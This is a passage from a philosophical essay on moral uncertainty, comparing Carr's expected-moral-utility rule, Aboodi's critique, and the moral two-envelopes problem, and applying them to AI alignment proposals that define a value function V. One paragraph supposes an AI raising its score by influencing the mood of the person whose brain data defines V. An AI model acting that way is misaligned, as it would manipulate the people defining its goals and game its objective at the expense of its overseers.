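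Carr treats moral value in this way. Let u be the function that gives each option its genuine degree of moral choiceworthiness, whatever that turns out to be. Its values are de dicto values, because the agent picks them out by that description and may not know what they are. Carr's rule, Maximize Expected Moral Utility, is to choose the option with the highest

E[u(a)] = Σ_λ cr(u(a) = λ) · λ,

where cr is the agent's credence and λ ranges over a finite set of values that u(a) might have. ("Moral utility" here means the same as choiceworthiness.) If she is also unsure about the facts, she adds up the values over every combination of a possible state of the world and a possible function, weighted by her credence in that combination.

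The diner is 1% confident that u gives eating meat a value of −1000 and 99% confident that the value is 3. The expected value is still −7.03, so she should go vegan. But −1000 and 3 are now two guesses at the same quantity, whereas before they were scores from two theories that might not share a unit.

The guesses can also be much less ambitious than theories. Someone may wonder whether eating meat is fine, slightly wrong or monstrous without having heard of utilitarianism or Kant. In a later paper, *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr recommends hypotheses that are "local, incomplete, and comparative". They concern the options at hand, and the agent defines the possible values in relation to one another.

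### Two reference outcomes

A number such as −1000 needs a scale, and the phrase "the genuine degree of moral choiceworthiness" does not provide one. Even if there is one true morality, it determines u only up to a positive affine transformation. Carr therefore fixes the scale by stipulating numbers for two reference outcomes that the agent knows to differ in value, much as the Celsius scale traditionally assigned 0 and 100 to the freezing and boiling points of water.

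The diner could use a plain vegan meal, o₀, and a delicious vegan meal that she would enjoy as much as the meat, o₁. She is certain that the delicious one is better, whatever the truth about animals. If she scores them 0 and 3, every other score states a ratio:

r(a) = [u(a) − u(o₀)] / [u(o₁) − u(o₀)].

Replacing u with k · u + m does not change the ratio, because m cancels within each difference and k cancels between the numerator and the denominator. If animals lack moral standing, eating meat has a ratio of 1, because it is as good as the delicious vegan meal. If they have standing, the ratio is about −333. The expected ratio is about −2.34, which is −7.03 divided by 3.

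The diner can test such a number against her moral judgment. Suppose that animals have standing, and that the kitchen that makes the delicious vegan meal sometimes serves meat by mistake. The scores imply that she should order the plain meal from somewhere safer if the risk of a mistake is above about 0.3%, because 0.003 × (−1000) + 0.997 × 3 is almost exactly 0. If she thinks that a larger risk would be acceptable, −1000 is too extreme. How much risk is acceptable is an ordinary moral question, and she can answer it without comparing two theories.

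The method fails if the agent isn't certain that the reference outcomes differ in value. On an ascetic view, tasty food might be no better than plain food. The ratio's denominator would then be zero, so a diner who took that view seriously would need a different pair of reference outcomes.

### How much someone used to like coffee

Carr compares moral uncertainty with uncertainty about one person's utility function, for example about how much someone used to like coffee. Suppose Ann's brother is making her a drink after years apart. He remembers that she preferred tea to water, but not how she felt about coffee, and he assumes that her tastes haven't changed. He scores water 0 and tea 1, and thinks there is a 40% chance that coffee scores 3 and a 60% chance that it scores −1. The expected score of coffee is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, which is less than tea's score of 1, so he should make tea.

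The score of 3 means that Ann would be indifferent between getting tea for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of coffee and otherwise water. Her brother is considering two utility functions, one on which she loves coffee and one on which she hates it, but nobody would tell him to find an exchange rate between them before making her a drink.

Comparing Ann with Bob was a problem because each has their own utility function. Ann's brother has two candidates for a single utility function, and at most one is correct. Moral theories are more like his candidates than like Ann and Bob, because they are rival accounts of the same subject. If that is right, the difficulty of comparing two people's utilities doesn't count against averaging over moral hypotheses.

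*Superintelligence 21* similarly compares an AI that learns what to value to a person who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what the friend needs. The person acts on their best guesses while trying to learn more about the friend's situation and preferences.

The analogy explains why averaging over rival hypotheses can make sense, but it helps less with choosing the numbers. Ann's brother has treated the gap between tea and water as equally important to her on both hypotheses. He could defend this by citing other things he knows about her, such as what she used to pay for a cup of tea or how thirsty she gets. But theories, as Hedden remarks, have no nervous systems to compare. If animals turned out to have moral standing, it isn't obvious what would show that the gap between the two vegan meals mattered just as much as before.

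### Objections to Carr's rule

One objection is that Carr has only relabelled the diner's table, since an agent who puts 1% on −1000 and 99% on 3 seems to have implicitly compared two theories. The reference outcomes strengthen this objection. In 2006 the philosopher Jacob Ross proposed comparing two theories by finding a pair of possibilities that they don't disagree about, treating the gap between those possibilities as equally large on both theories, and scaling everything else to match. The diner appears to be doing the same with her two vegan meals. The Stanford Encyclopedia groups Carr with MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord under the "universal scale" approach, which holds that every moral theory places options on one shared scale, but adds that rival theories may not share one.

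Carr's answer is that an agent who uses local hypotheses stipulates how their values are related when she specifies the hypotheses. For example, the hypothesis that eating meat has a value of −1000 differs from the hypothesis that it has a value of −999 because she has defined them that way, so she can assign them credences without first finding out how they are related. Complete theories, by contrast, already have their own scores, so anyone comparing two of them has to discover how the scores are related.

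The approaches also disagree about whether two theories are distinct if they differ only in that everything matters twice as much on one of them. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* explains that MacAskill likens choiceworthiness to electric charge, which objects really have in different amounts even though its unit is conventional. On his view, the two theories are therefore rivals. With Carr's reference outcomes, doubling every difference also doubles the gap between the two vegan meals, so the ratios stay the same and there is only one hypothesis. A defender of theory comparison might try to copy Carr's method by dividing theories more finely, but Carr replies that this would mean treating theories as different, in ways that matter for decisions, when their evaluations are identical.

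The proposal gives up the idea that there is an absolute amount by which things matter. Its benefit is clearest for someone whose doubts are about particular options. But a diner whose doubts come from reading two philosophers still has to turn their theories into credences about u, and Aboodi (2022) argues in *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison* that the diner may have no justified way to do this.

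Another objection is that the scale is arbitrary. It is, but rescaling the whole function doesn't change the decision. If the diner scores the delicious vegan meal 30 instead of 3 and leaves the plain meal at 0, then under the hypothesis where eating meat scored −1000, it now scores −10,000. The expected value becomes −70.3, and she still goes vegan. The choice of reference outcomes is less clearly harmless, because a different pair can sometimes change the decision.

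Many people have credences in whole theories, and these credences affect the result through their estimates of u, even though the rule never mentions theories. If the diner discovers a flaw in the best argument for utilitarianism, she may need to revise her estimate of how bad eating meat is. Similarly, an engineer who loses confidence in a theory of earthquakes should revise her estimate of the damage to a bridge, even though her formula for expected damage contains no such theory. Carr's rule doesn't specify exactly how a theory should affect the estimates. MEC does, but only for theories whose scores share a unit.

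Another complaint is that the rule doesn't constrain the credences. A diner who craves steak could put her 1% on −10 instead of −1000. Eating meat would then have an expected value of 2.87, and under the rule she should order the steak. The reply is that ordinary decision theory doesn't constrain credences either. A gambler can use it to work out how to bet given his credences, but not to work out how likely rain is. Whether his credences are reasonable depends on his evidence. The same is true of the diner, whose evidence includes moral arguments and her judgments about particular cases. If she chose −10 because she wanted steak, she made a mistake in forming her beliefs, and no decision rule could be expected to correct it.

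That is a reasonable division of labor, but it is less reassuring for morality than for the weather. Nobody has a record of correct moral values to check past estimates against, the way a forecaster can check years of predictions against what happened.

### Moral truth and written definitions

The same formula gives the expected value of Carr's u and of the V in the alignment proposals, because each is a single function with unknown outputs. But moral truth determines u, while a written definition determines V, so the two rest on different assumptions.

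For u to exist, there must be a moral truth that settles the ratios between differences in value, such as the ratio of −333 in the diner's case, and not only which option is best. If there is no moral truth, the phrase "the genuine degree of moral choiceworthiness" refers to nothing, just like "the largest prime number". If several incompatible moralities are equally correct, the phrase doesn't pick out a single function.

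V can be defined even if there is no moral truth. The definitions proposed by Christiano and others require only a process that returns a definite output and a rule for cases where it returns nothing usable. Someone who thinks morality is an illusion can still agree that V gives plan B a particular score, though the score may have no moral importance. If V turned out to favor torture, the obvious conclusion would be that V was badly defined. We couldn't conclude the same about u, because u is by definition the correct measure of what is morally choiceworthy.

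The definition of V also fixes its scale. An agent has to choose reference outcomes before she can state a credence about u in numbers, because u and 10 · u represent the same morality. But the process that defines V returns a particular number, and whether it is 0.62 or 0.062 is a fact about the process. The agent can therefore have a credence about that number without choosing a scale, although the people in the process may have had to choose one.

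Evidence about u is whatever bears on moral truth. Philosophers disagree about what that includes, and no experiment would settle the matter. Evidence about V is anything that helps predict the defining process. If the process consists of people deliberating, this evidence includes psychological studies, records of how similar people changed their minds, and results from running a smaller version of the process. For a definition like Christiano's from 2012, an unlimited computer could in principle settle the question by running the whole process.

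Moral arguments can be evidence about both u and V, but for different reasons. A sound argument for average utilitarianism supports the claim that u favors average happiness because the argument bears on what is true. It supports the same claim about V only if the people in the process would accept it. If people would go on finding an unsound argument convincing however long they reflected, it would be good evidence about V but no evidence about u.

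## How the exchange rate returns as a belief about the function's output

A system that maximizes the expected value of V needs probabilities for the numbers V might return, and it may have to derive them from beliefs about moral theories. Suppose it has read a lot of moral philosophy and thinks that the people in the defining process would probably come to favor average utilitarianism but might come to favor total utilitarianism. Neither theory specifies the number V would assign to a particular plan, so the system also needs a belief about the scale on which the process would express its conclusion.

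### One moral view on two scales

Suppose the system must choose between options A and B, and has a credence of 0.4 in one hypothesis about what the process would conclude and 0.6 in another.

| | First hypothesis (0.4) | Second hypothesis (0.6) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| Option B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| Option A, second view stretched | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.42 |
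| Option B, second view stretched | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Option A wins in the first pair of rows and option B in the second, although the moral view behind the second hypothesis is the same throughout. Doubling 0.2 and 0.4 and then subtracting 0.3 gives 0.1 and 0.5. If the process would treat every other option in the same way, the two versions differ only by a positive affine transformation, so a system certain of the second view would act the same way under either version.

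An expert on the second view couldn't tell the system which pair of numbers to expect, because the view contains only the rankings. But the system has to form an expectation anyway, because its choice between A and B depends on which pair it expects.

### Credence times expected scale

To put this in general terms, let T₁, …, Tₙ be the moral theories that the process might endorse, and let cᵢ be the system's credence that it would endorse Tᵢ. For each theory, choose a standard version of its scores, Sᵢ, for example by giving 0 and 1 to two selected outcomes. Suppose that if the process would endorse Tᵢ, then

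V(a) = kᵢ · Sᵢ(a) + mᵢ,

where kᵢ is positive. The system may be unsure of both kᵢ and mᵢ. Its expected value for option a is

E[V(a)] = Σᵢ cᵢ · (E[kᵢ | Tᵢ] · Sᵢ(a) + E[mᵢ | Tᵢ]),

where E[kᵢ | Tᵢ] is the multiplier it expects if the process endorses Tᵢ. The constants cancel when the system compares two options:

E[V(a)] − E[V(b)] = Σᵢ cᵢ · E[kᵢ | Tᵢ] · [Sᵢ(a) − Sᵢ(b)].

MEC's formula for comparing options has the same form, except that an arbitrary multiplier aᵢ replaces E[kᵢ | Tᵢ]. A theory's weight here is the system's credence that the process would endorse it, times the scale the system expects the process to use if it does. The exchange rate between T₁ and T₂ is E[k₁ | T₁] divided by E[k₂ | T₂]. The system's beliefs about V imply this number, even though the designer never wrote it down and the system may never calculate it.

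In the example, let the first two rows supply the standard scores, and let k be the multiplier for the second view. The first view favors A by 0.4 and the second favors B by 0.2, so A's overall lead is

0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × k × 0.2 = 0.16 − 0.12k.

The options tie when the expected k is 4/3. If the system thinks the original version (k = 1) and the stretched version (k = 2) are equally likely, the expected k is 1.5 and B wins by 0.02. If it has the same opinions about ethics but gives the stretched version only a 25% chance, the expected k is 1.25 and A wins by 0.01.

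The choice of a standard version is harmless. If someone multiplies S₂ by ten, V's output doesn't change, so k₂ falls to a tenth and their product stays the same. MEC includes no such correction. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes the resulting problem for an AI trained by trial and error on a reward equal to the credence-weighted sum of several theories' scores. If one theory uses "utils" and another uses "micro-utils", the second gets undue weight, because the same amount of value is a number a million times larger in micro-utils. The paper describes utilitarianism and deontology as apparently incomparable, and limits the weighted sum to theories that can share a scale.

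Converting a theory's standard scores from utils to micro-utils makes no difference to a system that maximizes expected V. But the process that determines V might report in utils if it endorsed the first theory and in micro-utils if it endorsed the second. The second theory's millionfold weight would then be part of an accurate prediction of V, and the system would have no reason to correct it.

V also gives a clear meaning to the distinction between credence and scale. A theory with a credence of 0.1 and an expected multiplier of 6 has the same weight as one with a credence of 0.6 and a multiplier of 1. An observer who saw only the agent's choices couldn't tell these apart, and when the theories are about moral truth, it is hard to say what the difference means. When they are hypotheses about V, the process has a 10% chance of endorsing the first theory and a 60% chance of endorsing the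 second, but V is expected to output larger numbers if the process endorses the first.

### What the derivation assumes

The formula assumes that the process would endorse exactly one theory on the list. If the process might endorse a compromise, or a view nobody has thought of, the system has to add hypotheses for those cases. The formula also assumes that V's numbers preserve how the theory ranks gambles.

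Another assumption is that the system knows each option's score on each theory. If it is unsure of the facts, it can use the option's average score on a theory, provided that the theory's multiplier doesn't vary with those facts. Suppose the gap between two options on some theory is either 1 or 100, with equal probability, depending on how many people the universe contains. Suppose also that the process would use a multiplier of 1 in the small universe and 0.01 in the large one, to keep its numbers manageable. The gap in V is then 1 in both cases, but multiplying the average gap of 50.5 by the average multiplier of 0.505 gives about 25.5. The correct calculation averages the products, or equivalently adds the covariance of k and S to the product of their averages.

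The system's choice must also leave its beliefs about the process unchanged, or the constants mᵢ no longer cancel. The LessWrong post *an attempt at preference uncertainty using vnm*, which contains an early form of the derivation, similarly assumes that "actions can't change what is right". For example, a cheerful person and a gloomy person might endorse the same theory after reflection, except that the cheerful one would score every outcome 0.3 higher. If an AI could influence the mood of the person whose brain data will define the process, it could gain 0.3 by cheering that person up, whatever the outcome.

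The alignment proposals differ in how well they meet this condition. In QACI, someone saves the question file before the AI is running, so the AI can't affect the file. Christiano and colleagues' chain of delegates includes people whose lives the AI's plans would shape, so those people's standards might depend on what the AI does. Christiano's 2012 process returns a single number linked to the AI's action. The formula then applies only if supposing a different action changes the AI's estimate of how well the action meets the process's standards, but not its estimate of the standards themselves.

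### Averaging over uncertain scales

The LessWrong post considers a person choosing between a hamburger and a salad who is unsure whether eating meat is very bad. It doesn't involve predicting a computation. The post derives a multiplier and a constant for each theory from the requirement that someone certain of one theory should act as that theory recommends. With n theories, n − 1 exchange rates remain open. The post treats these as further preferences of the person, who can fix each one by finding a case in which two options seem equally good to her. For example, if she would be indifferent between the hamburger and the salad at some credence that eating meat is very bad, that credence determines the rate.

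The post then suggests that a person who is unsure of the rates can use the rates' expected values. A commenter showed that this leads to a contradiction. Suppose k₂ is equally likely to be twice k₁ or half of it. If we set k₁ to 1, k₂ averages (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25, so the second theory seems to have the larger unit. If we set k₂ to 1 instead, k₁ averages 1.25, so the first theory seems to have the larger unit.

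When the multipliers describe V's output, the system doesn't need to set either of them to 1, because both are already in V's unit. Suppose the process might use one of two scoring methods, and the choice of method doesn't depend on which theory it endorses. Under method X, it would multiply the first theory's scores by 0.2 if it endorsed that theory, or the second theory's scores by 0.4 if it endorsed that one. Under method Y, the first multiplier is twice the second, but this ratio doesn't determine how large they are.

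| | k₁ under X | k₂ under X | k₁ under Y | k₂ under Y | Average k₁ | Average k₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y shrinks the second theory's scale | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Y enlarges the first theory's scale | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In the first row, the second theory's unit counts 1.25 times as much as the first theory's, and in the second row the reverse is true. These are the commenter's two results. Each normalization amounts to assuming that one theory's scale is the same under both methods, and the two assumptions lead to different predictions about V. Evidence about the process could favor either assumption.

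Another commenter suggested using the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two possible values. This would make the rate 1 in both rows and remove the contradiction. But it would give the wrong answer for V, whose expected value depends on the ordinary average.

Ordinary averages also give large multipliers more influence than small ones. In the choice between A and B, suppose k is equally likely to be 3 or 1/3. A would win if k were 1, the midpoint in ratio terms, but the average is about 1.67, so B wins by 0.04. Other things equal, a theory therefore gains weight when the system is less sure of the scale the process would use for it, if the uncertainty is about the factor by which the estimate might be too high or too low. A system that knows nothing about the scales has no neutral default.

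### Two people who can't decide about fish

Aboodi argues that a related difficulty faces Carr's rule, which is to maximize the expected value of moral choiceworthiness under that description. Extani, one of Aboodi's characters, is unsure whether eating fish is permissible because he is torn between the views of Peter Singer and W. D. Ross, who held that we have several separate duties that can conflict. If Carr is right that the trouble comes from comparing theories, thinking about functions instead should help Extani.

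Aboodi therefore imagines Extani*, who doesn't think about the theories at all. He finds a blog on which Singer recommends maximizing the expected value of a function F₁ for questions of this sort, and an old manuscript in which Ross recommends a function F₂. Extani* has a credence in each function but no reason to think that the functions use the same unit, so he would not be justified in averaging them as they stand. In the terms of the derivation, he has the credences and the standard scores, but no grounds for an opinion about the multipliers.

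Inti, another of Aboodi's characters, is at lunch and would like to order the fish. Animal suffering seems negligible to her next to human concerns, but she suspects that this intuition is a form of speciesism. Her companion Carr* asks her to evaluate her options first assuming the intuition is sound. Inti assigns 1 to eating the fish, −1 to avoiding it, and 0 to a morally neutral act such as leaning slightly to the left.

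Carr* then asks her to drop the intuition but keep the unit. Inti judges that the frustration of missing a meal she craves is as bad as before, so avoiding the fish still gets −1. Eating it now gets −6. She gives the two assumptions equal credence. Avoiding the fish then has an expected value of −1 and eating it has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−6) = −2.5, so she asks Carr* to take the fish away.

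A skeptic might ask what makes it true that Inti kept the same unit when she changed assumptions. Aboodi answers, much as Carr does, that Inti built both functions herself in one unit, so the comparison follows from their definitions. Aboodi thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who sees a problem in principle. This answer is persuasive, but it depends on Inti having good reason to think that the frustration matters equally on both assumptions. Her verdict can still hold if she is moderately wrong about this. If the second set of scores should be k times as large, she should still avoid the fish unless k is below 0.4.

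Aboodi concludes that what matters is how a person arrived at her hypotheses. Someone who relies on experts, or who is unsettled by disagreement with her peers, typically starts with views that share no unit, and it is hard to see how she could find the facts that would relate them. Someone whose own intuitions conflict may be able to build each hypothesis from a different consistent set of those intuitions, using the same unit for all of them. Aboodi uses Inti* to argue that avoiding theories isn't what helps. Inti* reasons exactly as Inti does but regards each function as representing a moral theory, so she is comparing values across theories, and her comparisons are as well justified as Inti's.

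This criticism doesn't refute Carr's formal claim. Aboodi accepts that an agent who has justified credences in functions with a shared unit can average them without any further comparison. Inti's case also shows that an agent can sometimes be justified in applying Carr's rule, which Carr hadn't shown. But the rule may be usable only where an explicit comparison of theories would be justified too. Aboodi notes that a case where the rule works but such a comparison couldn't be justified would dispel this suspicion, and that Carr doesn't provide one. In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr still leans toward this approach but grants that all proposed solutions, including this one, face objections, "even significant ones".

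### When a computation supplies the numbers

Carr* gives Inti another instruction, which distinguishes her problem from the AI's. She may not list two functions that would have the same practical implications in every case of purely factual uncertainty. In the choice between A and B, then, the pair 0.2 and 0.4 and the pair 0.1 and 0.5 couldn't both appear as hypotheses, since they express the same moral view. Inti has to settle the scale when she constructs her functions, and can't treat it as something to be uncertain about.

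A system estimating V can include both pairs among its hypotheses, because they predict different outputs. Hypotheses about V have a common unit, however the system arrived at them. Extani* can reasonably wonder whether any fact relates F₁ to F₂. But a system that expects the process to endorse either Singer's view or Ross's can ask what numbers the process would return in each case. The definition of V gives that question something definite to be about, which the two theories alone may not.

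A deterministic process has only one output, so if it endorses the first view, it never expresses the second on any scale. The exchange rate compares what the system expects in two cases, at most one of which is real. It is therefore partly a feature of the system's beliefs, and two reasonable systems with different evidence could have different rates. V adds a number that both systems are trying to predict. Arbital uses the term "ideal target" for the utility function an agent would have after taking all possible evidence into account. For V, that is the function the process returns. A system that knew this function would not need an exchange rate, because it would have only one function on one scale.

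Before that point, evidence can improve the system's estimate of the rate. Suppose researchers could run a short version of the process 100 times with slightly different starting conditions. In 40 runs it endorses the first view and scores options A and B 0.9 and 0.5. In the other 60 it endorses the second view, scoring them 0.2 and 0.4 in 15 runs and 0.1 and 0.5 in 45. The average scores are 0.435 for A and 0.485 for B. The system could calculate these averages without knowing which moral view each run endorsed. The formula also puts B ahead by 0.05, since the expected multiplier for the second view is (15 × 1 + 45 × 2)/60 = 1.75, and 0.16 − 0.12 × 1.75 = −0.05.

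Some kinds of evidence can't determine the scale. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards an agent is pursuing from its behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same best behavior in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The paper regards the difference as irrelevant, which is correct for an agent with a single known goal. But if these were two ways the process might express one theory among several, the first would give that theory three times as much weight as the second.

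Records of what people choose can therefore help the system predict which theory the process would endorse and how that theory ranks options and gambles, but choices alone don't reveal the multiplier. To estimate it, the system needs evidence about the numbers people give when asked to score things, or about why they would pick one scale over another. Short trial runs provide some of this evidence, though a group that deliberates for a week might score things quite differently from a civilization with an unlimited computer.

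Aboodi's diagnosis applies to AI systems in a modified form. A system that has learned about ethics mainly from books resembles Extani*. It may know in detail what Singer and Ross would recommend but have little idea how large the numbers would be if the process agreed with either of them. A system that has practiced predicting the outputs of small deliberations is closer to Inti, because it has used one unit from the start. Suppose both systems have the same credences in the two views behind options A and B, but the first expects k to be 1 and the second expects it to be 2. The first will choose A and the second B. Running the whole process would show which system was right about k only if the process endorsed the view behind B.

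## Choosing the unit of value

Under Carr's rule, a person can multiply all her numbers by ten without changing any decision, but using a different pair of reference outcomes to fix the scale may reverse a decision.

Suppose someone can relieve either one human or ten chickens of a similar pain. She gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On the unequal hypothesis, relieving a chicken is worth 0.01 times as much as relieving a human. On the equal hypothesis, the two are worth the same. Her unit of value could be the value of relieving one human or the value of relieving one chicken.

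| | Unequal hypothesis (50%) | Equal hypothesis (50%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten chickens, in human units | 0.1 | 10 | 5.05 |
| One human, in human units | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten chickens, in chicken units | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One human, in chicken units | 100 | 1 | 50.5 |

The chickens score about five times as much as the human in human units but only about a fifth as much in chicken units, even though her beliefs are the same throughout the table. Switching to chicken units multiplies every score under the unequal hypothesis by 100 and leaves scores under the equal hypothesis unchanged. This has the same effect as raising the odds on the unequal hypothesis a hundredfold.

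Someone who thought that chickens might not matter at all couldn't use the chicken unit, because she would have to divide by zero. But this doesn't rule out the chicken unit for someone who is sure that chickens matter at least a little.

### The two-envelopes problem

The example is a moral version of the two-envelopes problem from decision theory. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other. A player picks one and may then swap. If hers contains x, the other contains either 2x or x/2, and these seem equally likely. The expected amount in the other envelope then appears to be 0.5 × 2x + 0.5 × x/2 = 1.25x, which is a reason to swap. But once she has swapped, the same reasoning supports swapping back.

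The mistake is easier to see if the envelopes contain $10 and $20. Swapping gains her $10 if she holds the smaller sum and loses her $10 if she holds the larger, so on average she gains nothing. The argument treats x as a fixed unit, although x is $10 in one case and $20 in the other.

In *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik considers whether to spare one human or two elephants from pain. He supposes that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human (an outdated figure, kept to simplify the arithmetic), and that there is a 50% chance that moral weight is proportional to neuron count and a 50% chance that every animal counts equally. The two elephants are then worth either half a human or two humans, which averages 1.25 humans. But the human is worth either two pairs of elephants or half a pair, which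 averages 1.25 pairs.

Tomasik thinks the problem has a solution if the uncertainty is factual but not if it is moral. To illustrate the factual case, he imagines a single utility function that counts how many neurons fire per second in certain pleasure centers. In his example, scientists have measured this in humans, who score 1, but not in elephants, and a pair of elephants might score 1/2 or 2 with equal probability. Creating two happy elephants then has an expected value of 1.25, compared with 1 for creating one happy human. The calculation can't be reversed to favor the human, because the human's score isn't in doubt.

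In the moral version there are two utility functions, and either can be rescaled without changing how it ranks the options. If Tomasik multiplies the function that favors the human by 1,000, the human comes out ahead, 500.5 to 251. He regards this as the same problem as comparing utilities between people. He therefore warns against averaging moral weights at all, so someone torn between counting a chicken as 2/3 of a human and as 1/10 shouldn't settle on the average of 0.38. He prefers to imagine a parliament in his head, in which a faction for each weight bargains over how to spend his resources.

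Tomasik's factual case works because its unit doesn't depend on either species. Even if nobody had measured either species, an agent could form beliefs about both in neurons firing per second, just as the player can count both envelopes in dollars. The value function V in the alignment proposals has the same advantage, since one definition determines its numbers for both humans and chickens.

But beliefs about the ratio between those numbers are not enough to choose between relieving one human and relieving ten chickens. Suppose a human is equally likely to be worth a hundred chickens or one chicken. If we are certain that V assigns 1 to relieving a human, it is equally likely to assign 0.01 or 1 to relieving a chicken, so relieving the ten chickens has the higher expected value, 5.05 to 1. If we are instead certain that V assigns 0.01 to relieving a chicken, it is equally likely to assign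 1 or 0.01 to relieving a human, so relieving the human has the higher expected value, 0.505 to 0.1.

*The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights*, by Derek Shiller of the research organization Rethink Priorities, makes the same point about charities. An infallible oracle tells a donor that giving to a tuberculosis charity does either ten times as much good as giving to a charity that removes lead, or half as much. The tuberculosis charity seems the better bet. But suppose the donor is sure how much good the tuberculosis donation does, and would revise only her estimate of the lead donation. If the tuberculosis donation is worth 1, the lead donation is worth either 0.1 or 2. If she thinks these are equally likely, the lead donation is worth 1.05 on average, slightly more than the tuberculosis donation.

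### Reference outcomes outside the choice

Carr requires reference outcomes that are not at issue in the choice, which rules out both units in the chicken example but doesn't remove the problem. The person could instead use a stranger's sore foot on another continent. Nothing she does will affect it, and she is certain that the stranger would be better off without it. But she could also use a duck's sore foot there. If ducks count as much as chickens on both hypotheses, using the duck's foot as the unit favors the human, and using the stranger's foot favors the chickens.

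Let r(a) be the score of option a when she uses one pair of reference outcomes, and let g be the gap between another pair, measured in the same units. Moving to the other pair divides every difference by g, so the new expected difference between options a and b is

E[r′(a) − r′(b)] = E[(r(a) − r(b)) / g].

The sign can't change if g is the same on every hypothesis, or if g varies but her beliefs about it are independent of her beliefs about the difference between the options. In the chicken example, g and the difference both depend on which hypothesis is true. In human units, the chickens' value minus the human's is −0.9 on the unequal hypothesis and 9 on the equal one, which averages 4.05. Dividing these by the duck's weight, 0.01 and 1 respectively, gives −90 and 9, which averages −40.5.

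It is therefore sensible to choose reference outcomes whose importance doesn't depend on the matter in doubt. The diner's two vegan meals seem to meet this condition, since it is hard to see why animals' moral standing would change how much her enjoyment of food matters. She would get the same advice if she used a headache or a good night's sleep instead, because their importance relative to the meals is the same on both of her hypotheses. This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because she would also get matching advice from using ducks, geese or pigeons as the unit.

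Carr's view makes it difficult to say more, because it gives up the idea of an absolute amount by which things matter. Compare two descriptions of the person's doubt:

- Human pain certainly matters to a fixed degree, and chicken pain might matter much less.
- Chicken pain certainly matters to a fixed degree, and human pain might matter much more.

If only ratios are real, these descriptions represent the same state of mind, yet Carr's rule gives opposite advice depending on which one she uses. Adjusting her credences doesn't help, because "a chicken is worth 0.01 of a human" and "a human is worth 100 chickens" are the same claim. If there is a fact about which kind of pain keeps its importance across the two hypotheses, it is a fact about absolute amounts of value, which the method was supposed to avoid needing.

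Carr can reply that the person settles the matter herself when she specifies her hypotheses. This makes the hypotheses clear but gives her no reason to specify them one way rather than the other. Although the numbers the person assigns to a pair of reference outcomes are arbitrary, as Carr says, the choice of the pair is not.

A written definition of V can stipulate the unit. For example, it could state that relieving a human of a day's moderate pain always adds exactly 1. An AI system with equal credence in the two hypotheses would then help the ten chickens. If the definition instead assigned the value of 1 to relieving a chicken, a system with the same credences would help the human. Neither system would be mistaken about its own V, but the designer would have settled a trade-off between species through what may have looked like an arbitrary choice of unit.

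The stipulation therefore needs a reason. Philosophers have looked for one in what people know of their own experience, in values that rival theories share, and in the preferences of the person who is uncertain.

### Human experience as the fixed point

Rethink Priorities' Moral Weights Project estimates how much the welfare of various farmed animals counts relative to human welfare. It combines many theories about what an animal's behavior and brain reveal about its capacity for pleasure and pain. Every theory assigns a weight of 1 to humans and 0 to not existing as a being with welfare, so they all share two reference points.

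Shiller defends this choice by appealing to introspection. People know how much a pricked finger hurts before they know any neuroscience. If someone with a migraine learned the true ratio between human and chicken suffering, the migraine wouldn't hurt any more or less. New information about the ratio should therefore change her estimate of chicken suffering but not her estimate of human suffering. In Tomasik's example, this reasoning favors the elephants.

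The project assumes hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, so the argument applies only to uncertainty about how much animals feel. Shiller doesn't assume that humans have the same value on every moral theory. Human experience gives the person in the chicken example a natural unit if she is unsure how much chickens suffer, but pricking her finger won't help if she knows how much they suffer and is unsure how much their suffering counts.

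Readers of Shiller's post objected that the reasoning is suspiciously symmetrical even when the doubts are factual. One reader imagined that a human and an alien have each lost a companion in space, and that they can rescue only one of the two companions. Moral worth is proportional to the number of neurons, and neither knows how many neurons the other's species has. The human thinks there is a 25% chance that aliens have a tenth as many neurons as humans, a 50% chance that they have the same number and a 25% chance that they have ten times as many. The average is 3.025 times the human number, so the human wants to save the alien companion. The alien reasons in the same way and wants to save the human companion. The critic thought that both should save whichever companion is closer.

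Defenders replied that the human and the alien have different evidence, because each knows only one kind of experience firsthand. Another critic then described a person who has lost all memory of pleasure and pain. She thinks an alien's experiences might matter half as much as a human's, just as much, or twice as much, and she has no reason to favor either species. She therefore accepts a penny to help the human instead of the alien. Once she has had some human experiences, she uses them as her unit of value, concludes that the alien's experiences matter more on average, and pays two pennies to switch back. She could have predicted from the start that she would lose a penny overall.

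Shiller answers that no ordinary set of starting beliefs leads to this loss. In the story, whatever value she discovers human experience to have, she must think the alien's experience is equally likely to be worth half or twice as much. Suppose the highest value human experience could have is N. If she discovers that it is N, the alien's might be worth 2N, so her starting beliefs must have allowed higher values for aliens than for humans, and she should have favored the alien all along. The only alternative Shiller offers is to give zero probability to each possible value of human experience, which causes other problems in decision theory.

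That is a good answer to the charge of irrationality, but it makes the human unit harder to justify. The critic pointed out that someone who reasons this way needs beliefs about how intense experience might have been, so that she can compare them with how intense her own experience is. If her pains are worse than she expected, that is evidence that humans matter more relative to chickens. The critic had never seen anyone attempt this and suspected that the question made no sense. It is also hard to see how someone who has already felt pain would start forming such beliefs.

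One participant who defended human units added that an AI might actually be in the position of the person without memories. People start from their own experience and extend the idea of suffering to other animals, but an AI could learn about welfare without any experience of its own to use as a fixed point. The participant suggested that it could then use a moral parliament or another method that needs no common unit.

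### Values that theories share

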